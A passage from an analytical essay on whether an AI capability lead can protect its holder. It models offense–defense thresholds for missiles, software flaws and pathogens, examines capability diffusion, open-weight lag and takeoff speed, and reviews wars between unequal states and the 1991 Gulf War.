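If both sides double their missiles, *D*/*A* stays the same and the number of hits doubles. The attacker keeps gaining as both sides grow unless the defender can put up something like a solid wall of interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it can, since interceptors packed so tightly would interfere with and destroy one another.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much a lead helps a country. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a study of whether AI could let a state disarm a nuclear rival, puts the American force at 44 interceptors that each succeed 55 per cent of the time. If the United States fired four at each of 11 missiles, an average of 0.45 missiles would get through. With 440 interceptors against 110 missiles, an average of 4.5 would. The defender has four interceptors per missile in both cases, but it would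 probably lose no city in the first and several in the second.

Drones may behave more like armies. They can hover in a fixed region, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, so a defending swarm might be able to fill the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is plausible but far from certain.

Cunningham draws a related distinction between vulnerabilities that defenders can fix permanently and those they can only guard. If AI helps both sides find fixable vulnerabilities, such as most software flaws, these eventually run out and the defender benefits. Crowded railway stations need constant guarding, so finding more vulnerabilities there spreads the guards thinner and benefits the attacker. A leader trying to protect stations may therefore never reach saturation, however good its AI is at identifying the dangers.

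### A model of software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe also model the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers know about and the people who could fix them do not. A system contains *N* flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. Attacker and defender search at random, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker has found is

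E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) · (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender missed. Suppose there are 100 flaws and the attacker, with an effort of 10, finds 10 of them. If the defender's effort is also 10, it has fixed a tenth of all flaws, and the attacker can expect 9 of its 10 to still work. If the defender's effort is 50, 90 or 100, the attacker can expect 5, 1 or none to work.

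| Defender's effort | Usable flaws if the attacker's effort is 10 | Usable flaws if efforts are equal | Usable flaws if the defender leads 10 to 1 | Lead that holds the attacker to one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 9 to 1 |
| 50 | 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 25 to 1 |
| 90 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 9 to 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None needed |

The size of the defender's lead does not determine the outcome on its own. With a 10 to 1 lead, the defender leaves the attacker 0.9 flaws when the attacker's effort is 1 and the defender's is 10, 2.5 flaws when they are 5 and 50, and none when they are 10 and 100. The lead the defender needs rises to 25 to 1 when it has found half the flaws, then falls, and it needs no lead once it has found them all. A defender that has found half the flaws can be worse off than when it began if its rivals have also sped up.

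The model implies that better AI tools may help attackers at first and defenders later, because they increase both sides' effective effort. With equal efforts of 5, the attacker expects 4.75 usable flaws. Tools ten times as good raise this to 25, and tools twenty times as good reduce it to zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe made this argument in 2019. Real data are needed to determine whether developers now find and fix flaws faster than attackers find them.

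The model makes three simplifying assumptions: each side finds flaws independently of the other, nobody adds new flaws during the period, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. It also treats a flaw as fixed once it is found, which favors defenders because many users install updates late or never.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the pattern holds under more realistic versions of the first and third assumptions. But the assumption that discoveries are unrelated strongly affects the size of the threshold. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws in roughly the same order. In the extreme case, where everyone finds the easiest flaws first, a defender who searches even slightly harder than the attacker will find everything the attacker finds. A lead of 1.01 to 1 would then be enough, compared with 25 to 1 under random search.

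### When new flaws keep appearing

The assumption that nobody adds new flaws is the least realistic, since developers write new code every day. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models the defence of AI systems against attacks hidden in prompts, documents and long conversations. It assumes that each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding each remaining weakness, that defenders fix every weakness found, and that later updates never undo a fix. The probability that any of *N* weaknesses remains after *t* rounds is then at most *N*(1 − ε)^*t*. For 100 weaknesses and a 5 per cent chance of finding each one per round, 180 rounds are enough for 99 per cent confidence that none remain.

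Clearing weaknesses takes far fewer rounds of testing if each repair covers a whole family of similar attacks. If testers find one weakness at random each round and repair only that one, clearing 100 weaknesses takes about 519 rounds on average. If the weaknesses fall into ten equal families and each repair fixes a whole family, it takes about 29.

The result changes when the set of possible attacks keeps growing, for instance because the AI system accepts longer and longer conversations. Defenders will eventually block each particular attack, but they may never have blocked all of them at once. The leader's safety then depends on whether it keeps finding the newest weaknesses before attackers do.

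*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a race between attackers and defenders. New flaws arrive at a steady rate, defenders find them and queue them for repair, and each flaw draws a growing crowd of attackers until it is fixed. The expected number of attacks on a flaw is finite only if the crowd grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws and clear the queue. In the paper's example, the crowd grows at a rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at 0.25 and clear the queue at 0.20, and the average flaw suffers 34 attacks. When AI doubles the abilities of both sides, the crowd grows at 0.55, while defenders discover flaws at 0.50 and clear the queue at 1.20. The expected number of attacks is then infinite, despite much faster patching, because the crowd grows faster than defenders discover flaws.

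Most flaws would still attract a finite number of attacks, but the average is infinite because a few flaws that stay hidden for a long time attract enormous crowds of attackers. This assumes that the crowd keeps growing. If attackers lose interest over time, which Cosandal and colleagues also model, the average stays finite. With the original figures, defenders must become more than 2.2 times as capable if attackers become twice as capable, and more than 15 times as capable if attackers improve tenfold. A lead in overall ability also isn't enough if it comes from the wrong skill. A leader with excellent automatic patching but mediocre detection would gain almost nothing from extra patching.

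Attackers can also aim their effort at whatever the leader does worst. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker who invests in evasion when the defender is good at detection, and sends a flood of false alarms when the defender is good at telling real alarms from false ones. Each dollar spent on defensive AI buys less protection as the attacker adapts. Defence spread thinly over many systems can become almost worthless, but if a warning from one system improves detection on all the others, the number of systems stops mattering. A leader that shares warnings between its systems therefore needs a smaller lead than one that protects each system on its own.

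Defenders may not have to stop every attack if they can make attacking a waste of money. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the attacker gives up when

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (value of a break-in per day × search productivity) / cost of effort

Suppose a break-in is worth $1,000 a day to the attacker, and each unit of effort costs $40 and gives a 1 per cent chance per day of finding a flaw. A defender who takes an average of two days to find a flaw and two days to repair the damage after a break-in makes the attack unprofitable. If AI makes the attacker's search a hundred times as productive, the defender has to do both tasks ten times as fast, in about five hours each, because the two speeds multiply.

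This works against thieves, but for Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", people who value the damage itself, the right-hand side becomes very large. Majumdar and Chavan add that a defender may rationally choose not to pay for complete deterrence if it costs more than the losses it would prevent.

### The cost-exchange threshold

The calculation is simpler when the leader has to stop attacks one at a time. Here *k* is redefined as the cost of stopping an attack divided by the cost of launching it, which is 1/*r* in the earlier calculation. If AI cuts the leader's costs by a factor of *c* and leaves the attacker's costs unchanged, the leader needs *k*/*c* times the attacker's budget.

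In Pimpale's example from AI Frontiers, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so *k* is 10. An attacker who spends $1 billion on 1,000 missiles forces the defender to spend $10 billion. If AI lets the leader build interceptors for $100,000 each, then *c* is 100, and the leader can stop all 1,000 missiles for $100 million, a tenth of the attacker's budget.

Only the two sides' relative costs matter. If the attacker's AI is worse than the leader's but still cuts the price of a missile to $100,000, the attacker can buy 10,000 missiles for $1 billion, and the leader has to match it dollar for dollar. If AI makes the leader a hundred times more productive, a rival that stays within a factor of ten of the leader's productivity limits that advantage to tenfold.

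Pimpale's prices are round numbers for illustration, and real missile defence is much more expensive. In May 2026 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a national missile defence system would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. About 60 per cent of this would pay for 7,800 satellites that could engage ten intercontinental missiles launched at almost the same time, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). The satellites would therefore cost roughly $72 billion for each missile in the salvo. Even if each missile cost the attacker $100 million, *k* would be about 720, and if the leader cut its costs a hundredfold, it would still spend about seven dollars for every dollar the attacker spent.

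The budget office also concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the system, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Arms Control Association's *Trump’s Misguided “Golden Dome” Gambit* argues more generally that rivals can always build more missiles or different ones while the ratio favours offence.

Defence can be worthwhile even when *k* is high. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, objects to judging missile defence by this ratio alone, partly because this assumes the adversary knows the true ratio and is confident in that knowledge. A country might also sensibly pay $10 million to stop a $1 million missile that would otherwise kill 100,000 people. The ratio shows which side runs out of money first if both keep building, but a leader with a hundred times its rival's wealth could afford the higher cost of defence for a long time.

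### Leakage

The calculation so far assumes that one interceptor always stops one missile. Real defences leak, like the police in Bostrom's example, and leakage raises the threshold. If *n* attackers each have an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. To reduce that to 1 per cent, the leader must cut each attempt's chance of success a hundredfold, to about 0.001 per cent.

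Allowing for leakage removes most of the advantage in Pimpale's missile example. If interceptors work 55 per cent of the time, the leader needs 15 for each missile to keep the chance that any of 1,000 missiles gets through below 1 per cent. At $100,000 each, the interceptors cost $1.5 billion, against the attacker's $1 billion. The leader therefore has to spend one and a half times the attacker's budget instead of a tenth of it. At the original price of $10 million per interceptor, it would need 150 times the attacker's budget.

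How much leakage matters depends on how much harm one successful attack does. A leader that only wanted to stay in power might accept ten out of 1,000 missiles getting through. Six interceptors per missile would then be enough, and the leader would spend less than the attacker. It could not accept the same rate of leakage against a pathogen that spreads around the world.

Preemption helps because it reduces *n*. If the leader stops nine plots out of ten, 100 attempts remain out of 1,000, and the defence can tolerate a failure rate of one in 10,000. Preemption and defence can each make up for weakness in the other, as long as their failures are independent. They may not be, since a plotter clever enough to avoid the police may also avoid the sensors.

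Attempts are often not independent. If 1,000 attackers all use the same method and it has a 0.1 per cent chance of working, the chance of any success is 0.1 per cent, rather than the 63 per cent it would be if the attempts were independent, but if one attack succeeds, all of them do. A leader that assumed independence might therefore overestimate the chance of a disaster and underestimate its size. Attackers also learn from each other's failures, so the chance of success may rise with each attempt.

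### Whether the balance drops out

In most of these models, as in the simple calculation with *r*, the offense–defense balance still matters because it sets the threshold that the lead must pass. An attack that is ten times as cost-effective raises the threshold tenfold in both the ratio formula with μ equal to 1 and the cost-exchange calculation. A leader who has passed the threshold can ignore small changes in the balance, but a change from 10 to 1,000 could put the leader back below it.

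Saturation is the main exception. Once a defender covers every way in, no amount of effort helps the attacker, so the defender can be safe without a lead. Five divisions can hold the ten-place front against an army of any size. An AI lead can help its holder reach saturation sooner, but whether saturation is possible depends on the type of attack, particularly whether the defender can plug holes or has to guard them. A leader that also wants to protect other countries has more ways in to cover, and doubling the length of the front doubles the army it needs.

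The numbers come from deliberately simple formulas, so the general pattern of the results is more reliable than any particular threshold. Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model has a single round, in which both sides commit everything at once. They expect repeated rounds to leave the pattern unchanged but have not explored this in depth. The calculations also fix the attacker's budget in advance, whereas a real rival that saw a leader pulling ahead might give up, spend far more or attack early. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they spend heavily on deterrence and any wars are long and destructive. A lead that moves the balance partway towards offence could therefore leave both sides worse off than one that moves it all the way.

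The defender in these models also knows how many ways an attacker could get in, which a real defender would struggle to find out. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) distinguish growth in an existing kind of force, such as more drones or faster searches for flaws, from the introduction of a new kind. They think the effects of growth are easier to predict, because new weapons call for new tactics, which both sides discover partly by trial and error. A new kind of weapon changes the function that relates the two sides' forces to the outcome, so every threshold the leader has calculated changes too.

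## How takeoff speed and diffusion limit the time a lead can be used

A threshold lead is defined by comparing what two sides invest at one moment, as if their forces were already in place. In practice, the leader has to build its defences first, and meanwhile other actors buy, copy or steal the leader's capability. A four-month lead may provide no protection if the defence takes four years to build.

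### Who gains a capability, and when

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the spread of AI capabilities by the falling cost of training a model. The performance *p* that an actor can get by spending *i* dollars on training is

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *f*ₕ gives the number of computing operations that the money buys, and *f*ₐ gives the performance that those operations produce. Both improve over time. AI chips have given twice as many operations per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms for recognising images have halved the operations needed for a given accuracy about every nine months. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

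As costs fall, more actors can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and a given budget buys a better model (the performance effect). The biggest spender therefore moves ahead while the others reach its earlier level.

Suppose a capability X, such as finding serious software flaws unaided, appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. Large investors, who spend the most on advancing the frontier, reach X first. Secondary actors, such as companies that build AI into their products, reach it later. Individuals and small research groups reach it last, when the large investors already have better models.

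The two rates of improvement together cut the cost of training by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate, if X first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train, a company with $1 million to spend would reach it after roughly three and a half years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 after a little more than seven. The wait could be longer, because leading companies keep raising their budgets and no longer publish their best algorithms. It could also be far shorter, because people can use AI that others have trained, which the basic model leaves out.

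Someone with a modest budget and a specialised model might also gain a dangerous biological capability before the leader in general AI does, because specialised models can need far less computation. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as the language model GPT-3.

### When the leader stops improving

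A leader keeps its advantage only while better performance is still possible. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a company that spends a thousand times as much as its competitors gets a program that is hardly any more accurate. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. At the ceiling, the capability keeps spreading to more developers (the access effect) while the gains in the leader's performance shrink (the performance effect), so everyone else catches up. A ceiling can also be practical, when more skill is possible but of little use, as for a burglar who can already open every lock in the street.

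Once the leader's models are no longer better than its rivals', the offense–defense balance largely determines whether the leader can protect itself. It may still have an advantage in quantity, because it can run more copies. In head-to-head contests, even a tiny advantage in quality may matter a lot, as it does for a share-trading firm whose program reacts slightly faster than its competitors'.

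Pilz and colleagues warn that neither advantage may be enough in biotechnology, which may greatly favour attack. They suggest that even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a weaker one. They did not measure this, but if they are right, an advantage in AI alone cannot provide the threshold lead in parts of biology.

### The window

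The time between the leader gaining a dangerous capability and others gaining it is the leader's window for building a defence. Pilz and colleagues call it the "critical period" and think the success of society's response depends on how long this period lasts. If the window lasts *L* months and the defence takes longer, *b* months, to build and deploy, the leader and everyone it hopes to protect are exposed for *b* − *L* months.

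Suppose the leader's AI learns to design a dangerous airborne germ, and other people's AI can do the same four months later. The defence is to put air filters in public buildings. Engineers need six months to design the filters, and factories and builders need another 30 to make and install them. People are therefore exposed for 32 months after others can design the germ. Having a thousand times the attacker's resources instead of ten times doesn't help the leader protect people in buildings that don't have filters yet.

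Two other delays matter. Developers do not always notice at once what their models can do, and the leader cannot respond to a capability it hasn't noticed. Attackers also need time to turn a capability into an attack. If *n* is the time the leader takes to notice and *a* is the time the attacker takes to prepare, then

exposure = (*n* + *b*) − (*L* + *a*)

If noticing takes two months and the attacker needs a year to prepare, the exposure in the example falls from 32 months to 22. A state building an army of robots might need several years, which would give the leader time to respond. A small group with a recipe might need only a few weeks, so the leader would have the least time to respond to the actors who need the fewest resources.

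The leader can also start building defences early. A government could install air filters years before anyone's AI can design an airborne germ, because filters work against airborne germs in general, whereas much of the work on a vaccine has to wait until the germ is known. Pilz and colleagues advise governments to prepare early for capabilities that favour attack, and to control physical inputs such as synthetic DNA so that attackers cannot easily use a model's output.

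### How long the window is now

Open-weight models are the best guide to how long a lead over weak actors can be used. Anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and use the model without paying to train it. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares these models with the best proprietary ones on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. So the hobbyist who would have had to wait seven years for training to become cheap enough now waits about three months, although running a large model still requires expensive machines.

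The lag depends on the date and method of measurement. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day each day since. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the research group Epoch AI's own index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in the group's October 2025 estimate. The average gap in score was 8 points, according to Epoch AI. The best models have been improving by 14 points a year, and at that rate gaining 8 points would take about seven months.

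Part of this difference may come from how models are scored against each other. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that scores rise in jumps as companies release new models, so a follower's score rarely matches an earlier leader's exactly. Measuring the lag from the next leading model above the follower, as Raschka does, tends to underestimate it, and measuring from the one below tends to overestimate it. Fitting a smooth line through the scores avoids both errors.

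The lag also varies by subject. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an earlier model that Raschka puts 95 days behind on general ability at its release. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2 per cent overall on hacking, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. By October another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had done better. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places it level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

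In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and let only trusted defenders use it. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. They had about four months before GLM-5.3 came out in August with similar abilities and safeguards that failed against simple tricks in 64 to 100 per cent of the paper's simulated tests. Defenders also have to get repairs to users after finding flaws. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, by Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), shows with the Firefox browser that GLM-5.3 can turn published repairs into working attacks before users receive them.

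Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese developers differ more widely. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven on average. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says that the gap "has effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March, as Business Today (2026) reported. A difference of a few per cent can still take months to make up, so the two findings may be closer than they sound. They do conflict over who has led, since Stanford reports that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, while every leading model on Epoch's index has been American.

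The claim depends on the leader's lead over its nearest rival, which may be close to zero. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index in October, with Google's best model close behind. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so a leader could be further ahead than outsiders can tell.

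Theft could end a capability lead at once. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states or major terrorist groups may break into a leading company and steal its model weights. A state that copied a model on the day its training finished would have no lag for that model, and the leader might go on planning as if it had four months. The thief would still need computing capacity to run the model. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent, so a Chinese thief could run roughly a fifth as many copies. It would also have to steal again when the next model came out. These limits protect the leader against a state in a long conflict, but they give little protection if the thief passes the weights to a small group that needs only a few copies.

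Companies can also copy a model without breaking in, by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes growing concern in Washington that Chinese companies distil American models. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, compares the result to a rubber band, because open models keep springing back to within a few months of the leaders. It predicts that whether this continues will depend on how well the leading firms can protect their models from cheap copying.

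### What a fast takeoff would change

At the present pace, a four-month lead gives a modest advantage. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag between open and closed models at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks AI can complete. For closed models, this length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead equals 0.8 of a doubling, and the leader's AI can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the follower's.

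Suppose that AI takes over AI research and progress becomes ten times as fast. If the lag is still 4.4 months, it now covers eight doublings of task length, so the leader's AI can handle tasks 256 times as long as its rivals' AI can. An advantage that was barely noticeable could become overwhelming even though the lag is the same number of months. Handling tasks 256 times as long isn't equivalent to having a budget 256 times as large, but this growth in the advantage is why Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could be decisive.

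The faster pace helps less with the air filters. Engineers with much better AI might design them in under three weeks instead of six months, but factories and builders would still need 30 months. To finish within the window, the leader would have to speed up that physical work about eightfold too. This would be possible only if AI had also transformed manufacturing and construction, as the scenario Buterin criticised assumes. By contrast, a software repair that used to take six months of work could be ready in under three weeks, well inside the window. A fast takeoff therefore helps most with defences that mainly require thinking.

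This assumes that the rivals' lag stays at 4.4 months. If their research also becomes ten times as fast, the lag shrinks to about 13 days, which is all the time the leader would have to deploy anything. The leader's AI would again handle tasks only 1.74 times as long as the rivals' AI could. Which case is more likely depends on whether the AI that does the research stays private. Theft would also help rivals far more during a takeoff, since one successful break-in could erase a lead of eight doublings.

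*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. Segal reports that many leaders of AI companies expect current trends to continue, in which case superintelligence could arrive in three to five years. But he calls this "not a given" and thinks progress may need new breakthroughs or run into unexpected bottlenecks. He adds that if AI systems do learn to improve themselves rapidly, middle powers such as India and Japan may never catch up.

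Arrival dates are weak evidence of takeoff speed, and the evidence on speed is mixed. Epoch AI reports that its index has risen in a straight line since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024. One of those models scored 137, so a rise of 14 points a year would put the frontier at about 166 in October 2026. Google's best model scored 166, and two others scored somewhat higher. This looks like steady progress, although a takeoff might not show up on such an index until it was well under way. Mantell and Stewart also describe an experiment in which Epoch gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from its own research and design work to see whether they could replace its staff, and the verdict was "not yet".

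### From a better model to power

A leader could have the best model throughout the window and still gain little from it. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published in September 2026, argues that winning the AI race does not guarantee an economic or military benefit. To benefit, the winner has to deploy its AI, the AI has to provide a specific competitive advantage, and that advantage has to lead to victory despite the adversary's efforts to prevent it.

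CSET uses examples from chess, athletics, finance and cybersecurity, and finds that an AI advantage can be decisive, substantial, negligible or even harmful. It expects some decisive advantages, but thinks that the adversary's countermeasures and bottlenecks outside AI will limit their number, and that the leader's superiority may be "too small and fleeting" to provide many of them. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the research organisation CNAS, similarly argues that artificial general intelligence would not automatically make its owner dominant, and sets out ways in which Washington or Beijing could gain or lose influence through it.

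A rival can even overtake the leader by deploying faster. If the leader needs three years to equip its armed forces with a new model, and a rival whose model arrives four months later needs only two, the rival's forces will be ready eight months before the leader's. Segal writes that middle powers hope for something like this in the economy, where spreading AI widely might matter as much as inventing it.

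In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Aschenbrenner disagrees, arguing that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides assuming leads of different sizes. CSET's doubts fit a leader whose AI is 1.74 times as capable as its rival's better than one whose AI is 256 times as capable. But even a leader with a vast advantage would have to build things, persuade allies and act before its lead ended.

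### Whether the three variables reduce to one

The size of the lead, the speed of takeoff and the offense–defense balance can be combined for a single kind of attack. If AI doubles in ability every *T* months, a lead of *L* months is worth a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*). If *R* is the threshold lead for the attack, which depends on the balance, the leader's margin is

*M* = 2^(*L*/*T*) / *R*

The leader's advantage is large enough when *M* is more than 1. In the model of software flaws, the most demanding case needed a lead of 25 to 1, or about 4.6 doublings. The leader would have to be 26 months ahead at the present pace, but only 2.6 months ahead at ten times that pace. The formula is crude, because it treats a doubling of ability as a doubling of effort, but it shows that lag and speed together determine the size of the lead, the offense–defense balance determines how large the lead has to be,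 and speed determines how soon the leader gets there.

The margin doesn't include the time needed to deploy the defence. A fast takeoff could give the leader a margin of 10 against airborne germs, but people would still be exposed for the 26 months it took builders to install the filters. So the three variables reduce to a margin and a deadline, and a leader has to meet both.

A lead has to be compared with the threshold for each kind of attack separately. Suppose the leader has an advantage of 100 to 1, and needs 25 to 1 to be safe from software attacks, 150 to 1 for missiles and 10,000 to 1 for a pathogen. Its margins, meaning the advantage it has divided by the advantage it needs, are 4, 0.67 and 0.01. If the leader doubles its advantage, it becomes safe from the missiles, but its margin against the pathogen is still only 0.02. Since the attacker chooses the kind of attack, the leader's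 safety depends on its smallest margin.

This smallest margin could be used as a single overall measure, but anyone calculating it would have to know the balance for every kind of attack, including those nobody has thought of. They would also need a separate margin for preemption. The lead also differs between subjects, as Kimi K3's poor hacking scores show. Whether the balance affects the harm from one kind of attack depends mainly on the size of the lead and whether the defence is ready in time.

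| Situation, for one kind of attack | What determines the harm |
|---|---|
| Lead above the threshold, defence ready in time | The leader keeps harm to the stated level, and modest changes in the balance make no difference |
| Lead above the threshold, defence late | How many attackers act before the defence is ready, and whether the leader can preempt them |
| Lead below the threshold | The balance, unless the leader can preempt the attack |
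| AI at a performance ceiling | The balance, and how many copies each side can run |
| Defender covers every way in | Very little harm occurs, even without a lead |

With lags of three to seven months, a leader can be in the first of these situations only if it can deploy its defence within a few months, started work early, or faces attackers who are slow to prepare.

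## What military history shows about large leads

Strong states have often fought much weaker ones, and a few armies have had far better weapons than their enemies. If a large enough lead decides a conflict, the side with the lead should have won most of those wars.

### Wars between unequal states

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) collected 197 wars fought between very unequal sides from 1800 to 1998. He measured a state's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers usually have to keep forces elsewhere, and counted the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's, which means the original ratio was at least ten to one. In 1965, for example, the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, against North Vietnam's 19 million and 256,000,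 a ratio of about 50 to 1 after halving.

A later book with the same title, Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars*, covers 200 wars up to 2003. The strong side won 71.5 per cent of them, but its share of wins fell from 88 per cent in 1800–49 to 80 per cent in 1850–99, 65 per cent in 1900–49 and 49 per cent in 1950–99. The last drop amounts to seven wars out of 43 and could be luck, but the fall since the early nineteenth century is too large to be luck.

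Some of the strong side's recorded defeats result from how the wars are classified. Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars, including the Korean War, as losses for the strong side. His measure of power also excludes technology and skill, which he treats as factors that multiply or divide power. Israel in 1967 and Japan in its 1894–95 war with China therefore count as weak states that won, although both had the more capable forces. An AI lead is mainly a lead in technology and skill, so this measure would largely miss it.

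The ratio also makes the advantage sound larger than it is. It multiplies population by number of soldiers, so a state with 3.2 times as many of each has a ten-to-one advantage. These wars are good evidence that being several times bigger doesn't guarantee victory, but much weaker evidence about what happens when one side is a hundred times better.

### Strategy and stakes

Arreguín-Toft thinks the strong lose when they choose the wrong strategy for the enemy they face. A direct strategy tries to destroy or block the other side's armed forces, while an indirect one tries to break its will to fight. The weak side's indirect strategy is usually guerrilla warfare, which avoids battle and gives up territory to gain time. The strong side's is what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, such as bombing cities or putting civilians in camps. When both sides fought in the same way, nothing shielded the weak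 side from the other's greater strength, and the strong side won 76 per cent of the wars. When one side fought directly and the other indirectly, the weak side won 63 per cent. Those wars also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7 for the others.

Both patterns occurred in the Vietnam War. American troops destroyed the North's regular units whenever those units stood and fought, so the North put more of its effort into guerrillas, who avoided open battle. Arreguín-Toft judges that the United States had defeated the North militarily by 1969. But the war went on for another four years, and American public opinion turned against it.

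This is a plausible account of individual wars, but it explains little of the long-term decline in the strong side's win rate. Wars in which the two sides' strategies differed rose from 5.9 per cent of the total in 1800–49 to 22.2 per cent in 1950–98. If the strong side had always won 76 per cent of wars with matching strategies and 37 per cent of wars with differing ones, its overall win rate would have fallen only from about 74 to 67 per cent. It actually fell from 88 to 49. The classification is also inconsistent. Arreguín-Toft's text treats Vietnam as a war of differing strategies, but his list of cases marks it as a war of matching ones. The last period has only eight wars of differing strategies, so reclassifying a few would change the result.

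Mack (1975) argued earlier, in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, that the two sides have different amounts at stake. Rebels in a colony can't invade the great power, but the great power is already occupying their country. The war is therefore total for them and limited for the great power, where it competes with taxes, elections and everything else people care about. Even at the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, American troops there made up less than a quarter of one per cent of the US population. France crushed the rebel organisation in Algiers but still gave up Algeria within four years, partly because its use of torture had turned people in France against the war.

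Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states sometimes care a great deal about small wars. Britain fought two Boer republics because it believed that its hold on India depended on the sea route round the Cape. Unequal stakes also can't explain why some of these wars end quickly, or why strong states have done worse over time. The two accounts are fairly compatible, though, because strategy affects how long a war lasts and the stakes affect how long the stronger side will tolerate it.

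For an AI leader, these wars are mostly evidence about preemption. In nearly all of them, the strong side was trying to impose its will abroad, and its own survival was never in doubt. France and the United States remained great powers after losing such wars. But preempting weak actors, as in Bostrom's scheme of universal surveillance, would mean controlling people in other countries for years, the task strong states have found hardest.

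Better technology might make guerrillas easier to defeat. They need somewhere to hide and people who will support them, and AI surveillance could take away their hiding places. Strong states have used brutal means to deprive guerrillas of shelter and support before. Russia felled much of Chechnya's forest to defeat the fighters who sheltered there, and Britain put Boer families in camps where as many as 28,000 women and children died. Other leaders have held back. In 1967 the American defence secretary Robert McNamara concluded that pushing North Vietnam to its breaking point would mean something close to genocide. So some defeats of strong states reflect limits on what they were willing to do, not a lack of power, and a lead in AI would not necessarily change those limits.

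### Technology and mistakes in the Gulf War

The 1991 Gulf War is a better test of a lead in technology. A US-led coalition of 795,000 troops destroyed an Iraqi army of several hundred thousand and lost 240 people, fewer than one per 3,000 soldiers and less than a tenth of Israel's rate in 1967. Most published forecasts of coalition deaths were more than ten times too high.

*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) finds that neither of the usual technological explanations for the coalition's success in the 1991 Gulf War fits the record. One is that bombing destroyed the Iraqi army or its morale before the ground war began, and the other is that American tanks could see and shoot much further than Iraqi ones. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and many of their crews fought back. The US Marines, mostly in tanks of a 1960s design, lost fewer tanks than the Army did with its newest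 ones. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, a practised opposing force with simulated Soviet-designed tanks almost always beats units that have the newest American tank.

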